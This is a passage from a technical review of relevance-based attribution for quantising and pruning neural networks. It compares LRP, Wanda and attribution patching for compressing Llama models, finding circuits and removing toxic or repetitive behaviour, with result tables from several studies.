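|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 2 | 1.12 | 1 instead of 0 |
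| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0 instead of 1 |

The relevance of a single weight in a fully connected layer is the message that passes through it, $R_{i \leftarrow j}$. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many positions, so the weight's relevance is the sum of the messages from all of them. Becking and colleagues take absolute values, because a weight that counts against one class may help another. They use α = 2, β = 1 in convolutional layers, because β = 0 can overlook inhibitory weights, and the ε rule in fully connected layers.

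A comparison at 4 bits, with nearly equal shares of zeros, shows what relevance adds. Compression is the original file size divided by the new file size.

| Network and task | Original accuracy | Without relevance: accuracy, zeros, compression | With relevance: accuracy, zeros, compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 89.5%, 94.0%, 102× | 90.6%, 94.7%, 103× |
| Fully connected network, spoken commands | 88.2% | 86.8%, 80.4%, 37× | 87.9%, 80.5%, 29× |
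| ResNet-18, Pascal VOC | 73.4% | 71.7%, 74.9%, 24× | 72.5%, 74.7%, 23× |

Relevance raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but the VGG-16 file shrank about a hundredfold with or without it. Going from 32 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of eight, and the rest comes from efficient coding of the many zeros.

For spoken commands, the version with relevance was more accurate but 26% larger at the same share of zeros, probably because relevance moved some of the surviving weights to less common centroids, which take more bits. At 2 bits, the version with relevance reached 87.5% accuracy with 37-fold compression, 0.6 points better than the older method at that size. Relevance therefore helps, but less than a comparison by share of zeros alone would suggest.

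### Relevance during training

Becking and colleagues train the network for 20 more rounds, keeping a quantised copy and a full-precision copy. The quantised copy processes the training data and supplies the gradients, which are used to update the full-precision copy. After each batch, the method recomputes the relevance scores and reassigns every weight to a centroid. A weight set to zero after one batch can become non-zero again after the next if its relevance rises, whereas one-shot pruning can't correct its mistakes this way.

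Relevance therefore acts as a training signal in ECQx, though less directly than in *Training with Explanations Alone*, where the network has to match a given heatmap. The ECQx network still learns from its ordinary loss, and relevance only influences which weights are zero during training.

Becking and colleagues suggest that removing and restoring weights may also help the network generalise, much like dropout, which switches off random units during training. Their experiments don't separate this effect from the benefit of keeping the right weights. Shuffling the relevance scores among the weights of each layer would separate the two, because the same amount of removing and restoring would take place, but the scores would no longer indicate which weights are relevant.

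Unlike Yeom and colleagues, Becking and colleagues start the relevance calculation from the logit of the correct class so that uncertain predictions count less. This may suppress misleading scores from images the network classifies poorly. It also gives less protection to weights used for difficult classes, an imbalance that Yasui and colleagues later tried to control.

The extra computation made each round of training take 1.2 times as long for the fully connected network, 2.4 times for VGG-16 and 3.2 times for ResNet-18. The αβ rule accounts for part of the extra time, since the software runs one backward pass for positive contributions and another for negative ones. Becking and colleagues propose computing relevance less often, which would save time but mean using older scores between updates.

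## 2025 and 2026: compressing language models, finding circuits and removing behaviours

Becking and colleagues had scored individual weights to decide how to quantise a network. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues used such scores to prune language models. They average each weight's relevance over a set of reference samples and use these averages to choose which weights to delete, without retraining the model.

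The effect of deleting weights depends on the samples used to score them. If the samples are general text, the lowest-scoring weights are those that matter least to the model overall, and deleting them compresses it. If the samples are examples of one task, deleting the lowest-scoring weights leaves a circuit, a small part of the network that is sufficient for that task. To remove a behaviour such as toxic output, one computes scores on both toxic and ordinary samples and deletes the weights that matter mainly for the toxic ones.

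### Scoring a single weight

As in the quantisation method, a weight's relevance is the sum of the messages that pass through it, here over all tokens $t$:

$$R_{w_{ij}} = w_{ij} \sum_t a_i(t)\, \frac{R_j(t)}{z_j(t)}$$

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use the ε rule with ε = 10⁻⁶ in linear layers and AttnLRP's rules for attention. Their main comparison is with Wanda, a pruning criterion from 2023 that needs no backward pass. It multiplies the size of a weight by the overall size of the activations that reach it:

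$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \sqrt{\sum_t a_i(t)^2}$$

For compression, they ranked weights by absolute relevance and removed the same share from every row of each weight matrix, because this had worked best for Wanda. A row holds all the weights that lead into one unit $j$. For a single token, relevance and Wanda's criterion put the weights in a row in the same order, because $R_j/z_j$ is the same for all of them.

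Within a row, the Wanda and LRP scores differ only in how they combine tokens. Wanda squares the activations, so every token adds to the score. LRP multiplies each activation by $R_j/z_j$, which can be negative, so tokens can cancel. If an input has an activation of 2 at two tokens and the factors are 1 and −1, LRP gives its weight a score of zero, while Wanda gives it 2.83 times the weight's size. The signed sum connects the score to the model's output, but makes it noisier when there are few samples. Comparing weights only within a row ignores how much unit $j$ itself matters, which LRP measures and Wanda does not.

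### Compression with general text

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed half of the weights in the linear layers of three Llama models. They used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, as reference samples and repeated the experiment with three different draws. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on seven tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 8 corresponds to a choice between eight equally likely tokens.

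| Model | Measure | Unpruned | Weight magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Perplexity | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| TinyLlama | Accuracy, % | 48.74 | 41.38 | 45.46 | 44.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, % | 59.67 | 51.26 | 55.92 | 54.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, % | 63.91 | 38.77 | 57.07 | 55.18 |

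Wanda did better than LRP in five of the six rows. LRP's only lead, 0.04 in perplexity on Llama-3-8B, is smaller than its standard error of 0.05. On the individual tasks, LRP beat Wanda in three of 21 comparisons. Both did far better than weight magnitude, and both got much worse when more than half of the weights were removed.

LRP improved with more samples, and 8,192 passages brought TinyLlama's perplexity down to 11.35, slightly below the 11.52 that Wanda reached with 128. LRP took about five seconds per passage and Wanda about one, so the full LRP run took more than 11 hours, compared with about two minutes for Wanda. LRP also needed about 60 gigabytes of memory for a single passage, while Wanda needed 5. Wanda, the simpler criterion, is therefore the better choice for plain compression.

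### Removing whole rows

Choosing which whole units to delete is a different problem, because the scores must be comparable between units and between layers. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested this on five models. They ranked all the rows of a model's linear layers in one list and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, without retraining. They computed the scores from 128 short Wikipedia passages. The table gives the perplexity after zeroing 30% of the rows. The last column shows the results when rows are ranked by the average of their AttnLRP and integrated-gradients ranks.

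| Model | Random | Wanda, summed by row | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 548,318 | 359,248 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 101,662 | 347,227 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 762,286 | 360,083 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 million | 19.5 million | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.2 billion | 907,000 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

Both attribution methods were far better than the simpler criteria at finding rows that the model could do without. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients on the two smallest models and worse on the three larger ones, but it needs less computation, since integrated gradients used 16 backward passes per sample. Wanda's failure here is consistent with its success in the previous experiment, because it was designed to compare single weights within a row, whereas Eswar and colleagues added up its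 scores in each row and compared the totals across the whole model.

None of these models would be usable. Even a perplexity of 149 is far worse than the unpruned Llama-3.2-1B's 16.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 0.671 to 0.292 with AttnLRP, compared with 0.316 with random removal and 0.383 with integrated gradients. The differences at lower pruning rates matter more in practice. With 5% of the rows removed from Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity was 21 with AttnLRP and 844 with Wanda.

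Eswar and colleagues also ran a control that was missing from the early pruning experiments on image classifiers. They removed as many rows from each layer as an attribution method had, but picked the rows within each layer at random. On Llama-3.1-8B, this control gave a perplexity of 459 with AttnLRP's distribution over layers, better than the 830 from the rows AttnLRP had picked. For integrated gradients, the control gave 1,301 and the method's own rows gave 98. So on this model, at this pruning rate, AttnLRP's advantage over random removal came from how many rows it took from each layer, and its choice of rows within layers did not help. For integrated gradients, both the number of rows taken from each layer and the choice of rows helped.

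The same study shows that a stable ranking can still be a poor one. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda's ranking from eight samples correlated with its ranking from 128 at 0.9998, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for AttnLRP. Wanda was the most reproducible criterion but did the most damage. For AttnLRP, the rows selected for removal using eight samples and using 128 had an overlap of about 0.78 when converted to the measure used earlier for image classifiers, compared with 0.30 expected by chance. The eight samples were part of the 128, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it is.

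### Measuring attention heads directly

A model like Llama-3-8B has only about a thousand attention heads, so one can switch off each in turn and measure the effect on the loss. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this on problems from three reasoning datasets. They converted each head's effect into a factor between 1 and 10, multiplied the size of every weight in the head by that factor, and removed the weights with the smallest products. Feed-forward blocks have no heads, so they gave the weights in those blocks the average factor of the heads in the same layer. They did not use LRP or compare their method with it.

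After the new method removed 20% of the weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model answered 70.8% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% after pruning with Wanda. Wanda did better on school mathematics, scoring 72.1% against 65.4%. When the new method removed 50% of the weights, the model's perplexity rose to 428, which Sheth and colleagues attribute to the method's crude treatment of the feed-forward blocks.

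Their comparison with Wanda needs caution. They report a perplexity of 55.6 for Wanda with half the weights removed, while Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues measured 9.86 on the base version of the same model, so the two groups probably ran Wanda differently. Some scores also rise as more weights are removed. Under Wanda, Llama-3 solved 59.5% of the mathematics problems with a tenth of its weights removed and 72.1% with a fifth removed. An answer counts only if it appears in a fixed format on the last line, so formatting may explain part of the variation.

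Sheth and colleagues also scored the heads on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems. Perplexity after pruning was similar, but the model tended to do worse on mathematics and science questions. They give no figures for this. The result fits the view that the content of the samples determines which abilities survive pruning, and it implies that perplexity can fail to reflect the difference.

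### Finding a circuit with examples of one task

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues deliberately used this dependence in their second experiment, on indirect object identification. In this task, after "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The researchers scored the relevance of the parts of OPT-125M, a small language model from 2022, on 128 sentences of this type, and repeated this with six different sets. They deleted the least relevant parts while measuring accuracy on the task. The more a method can delete before accuracy falls, the smaller the circuit it has found.

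LRP found smaller circuits than Wanda, the gradient or activation size, both for single weights and for whole neurons in the feed-forward blocks. For single weights, each method ran in its best setting. Wanda removed the same share from every row, whereas LRP and the gradient ranked the weights of all layers together. This agrees with the formulas above. LRP's advantage lies in comparing units with one another, and the row-by-row setting of the compression experiment had removed that advantage.

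Pruning attention heads failed with every method tested, as accuracy fell soon after the first heads were removed. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues conclude that the heads of this model work together on the task. Wanda could not be used to prune heads because its score applies to a single weight and its input, and a head involves several weight matrices.

The experiment shows that the surviving weights are sufficient for the task. Deleting this circuit and keeping the rest of the model would test whether they are also necessary. They may not be, because a network with redundant parts may contain several circuits that each suffice.

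### Relevance patching

Researchers who study circuits usually test a component by activation patching. They run the model on a sentence $x$ and on a second sentence $x'$ that differs in one respect, for instance with the two names swapped. They then run the model on $x$ again, but replace the activation of component $n$ with the one from $x'$. The component's effect is the change in an output measure $L$, such as the difference between the logits of the two names:

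$$c(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

This is a real intervention, but it takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient:

$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

If the replacement activation is zero, this is the Taylor estimate from the first section, with its sign.

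*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP. In any layer, a unit's relevance can be written as its activation times this coefficient, $R_i = a_i \rho_i$. Both methods need the same number of passes. RelP treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant, passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, and halves it at multiplicative gates. Linear layers follow the basic rule and attention has no special rule, so the method is ordinary backpropagation with two or three changes.

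The earlier RMSNorm example shows what the frozen divisor does. The input is (3, 4) and the output is the first entry after normalisation, 0.85. Patching one entry to zero has these effects:

| Entry set to zero | True change | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 3 | −0.85 | −0.54 | −0.85 |
| Second, 4 | +0.57 | +0.54 | 0 |

RelP calculates the exact effect of the entry that carries the signal but misses the effect of the entry that acts only through the divisor. Attribution patching captures the second effect but misestimates the first. Which method is better for a real model therefore depends on which kind of effect dominates in that model, and this can only be determined by experiment.

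Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences from the indirect-object task. Each cell in the table gives the correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
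| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

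RelP was closer than attribution patching to the true effects in 23 of 24 comparisons; the exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The gains are large for the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks but mostly small for attention outputs, because attribution patching already did well there. The weakest results come from Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. A correlation of 0.55 means the estimates account for only about 30% of the variation in the true effects. Two Qwen2 models are too few to show a trend with size, but someone working on a model that large or larger should check a sample of components by activation patching.

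In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to search Pythia-70M for the circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". The circuit's units were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a small number of more interpretable signals. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring features, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained on new sentences. About 100 features preserved most of the performance, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons. RelP's circuits were about as good as those from integrated gradients, which used ten steps and correspondingly more computation.

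All these tests use sentences built from templates, with a known second sentence to patch from, and consider the prediction of only a single next token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, the corrected estimate is

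$$\hat c(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Software can compute $H\delta$ with one more backward pass, without storing $H$. Earlier repairs were based on the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the component's curvature (correlation 0.04), so most of the error arises in the layers that follow.

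In the RMSNorm example, the correction changes the first estimate from −0.54 to −0.84, which is almost right. But it changes the second from 0.54 to 0.79, which is further from the true value of 0.57. A large change in activation can take the model beyond the range where two terms are enough. Splitting the change into several steps and correcting each one fixes this.

The table gives the average error on the five attention heads or other components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

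| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps remove most of the error on the indirect-object task for GPT-2 and Llama, but a single step doubles the error for Pythia-410M. Extra steps hardly reduce the error on factual questions. These tests replaced a word with a random one, which may disturb the model too much for any local approximation to be accurate.

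A correction that is large relative to the first estimate can also be a sign of a large error, which RelP does not provide. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

The computation required is a serious objection. Each head needs its own correction, which Zhang and Wang count as two backward passes per head and sentence for a single step. Activation patching needs less work, one forward pass per head and sentence, and gives the exact effect, so someone who has flagged the doubtful heads could patch them instead.

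Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it had been tested on whole layer outputs rather than single heads, so the two remedies have not been compared on the same components. RelP needs no more computation than attribution patching, but it requires choosing propagation rules for each architecture. The correction works on any smooth model without such choices.

### Removing a behaviour

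The third use that Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues propose combines two sets of reference samples. For each neuron or weight, they subtract its average relevance on unwanted samples from its average relevance on general text,

$$R^{\text{diff}} = R^{\text{general}} - R^{\text{unwanted}}$$

and delete the parts with the lowest differences.

A part with a low difference may still matter for ordinary text. Suppose neuron A has a relevance of 0.9 on toxic samples and 0.5 on general ones, and neuron B has 0.3 and 0. The differences, general minus toxic, are −0.4 and −0.3, so A is deleted before B, even though only A is relevant to ordinary text. The experimenter therefore has to measure what else the deletion damages.

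The toxicity test used 93 prompts to which OPT had responded with text that an automatic classifier rated at least 0.9 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The general samples were 128 passages from C4. Deleting 100 neurons from the first layer of the feed-forward blocks, about 0.3% of the neurons there, clearly lowered the average toxicity of the responses without worsening perplexity on Wikipedia text. The reduction in toxicity varied greatly between prompts. Deleting the same number of neurons chosen by Wanda or the gradient reduced toxicity less.

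They treated repetition in the same way, using 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a response by its length, so "stop stop stop stop" would score 0.25 if each word is one token. Deleting about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the same layers, made the responses more varied, again with little change in perplexity.

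Perplexity is the only evidence that the deletions left the rest of the model intact, and it can miss damage that affects few tokens. If a deletion doubled the model's uncertainty at one token in a hundred, perplexity would rise by only 0.7%. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues ran no question-answering or reasoning tests on the corrected models, although they had done so for the compressed ones. It is also unknown whether the model pruned in the repetition experiment could still copy words when it should. Some of the experiment's prompts ask for repetition, such as "Echo these words:", and a model also has to copy words to complete the indirect-object sentences.

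The evidence that the behaviour itself has gone is also limited. The prompt-by-prompt results come from the same prompts used to select the neurons, and the experiments didn't test other toxic prompts. In the repetition tests, the model always generated the most probable next token, which encourages loops, so sampling from the probabilities might also have reduced repetition. The experiments on removing behaviours used only OPT, so they don't show whether 100 neurons, or a similarly small share, would be enough in a much larger model.

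### Explanations and confidence after pruning

A pruned model may keep its accuracy and still change in other ways. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers whose output was most similar to their input, and tested the models on eight datasets. Accuracy often held up well. Removing eight of Llama-2-7B's 32 attention layers lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 74.2% on easy science questions and from 43.4% to 43.0% on harder ones.

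They then tested whether attribution scores still identified the words the model relied on. They deleted the highest-scoring words, or kept only those, and recorded the model's confidence. The scores came from Kernel SHAP and LIME, which both use many altered inputs. They also measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a gap of 20 points. The reliability of the scores and the calibration often got worse, and both fluctuated as they removed more layers, even where accuracy stayed the same.

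The two findings may partly reflect the same effect. The test of explanations measures how far a model's confidence falls when words are removed. If the model has become less confident overall, its confidence has less room to fall, so its explanations will seem worse even if they pick out the right words.

Tropeano and colleagues used neither LRP nor weight pruning, and they limit their conclusions to removing whole layers. But Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues didn't measure calibration or explanation quality after deleting weights, so their results can't rule out similar damage. An attribution describes the model it was computed on, so a user who wants to explain the pruned model has to compute and test the scores again.
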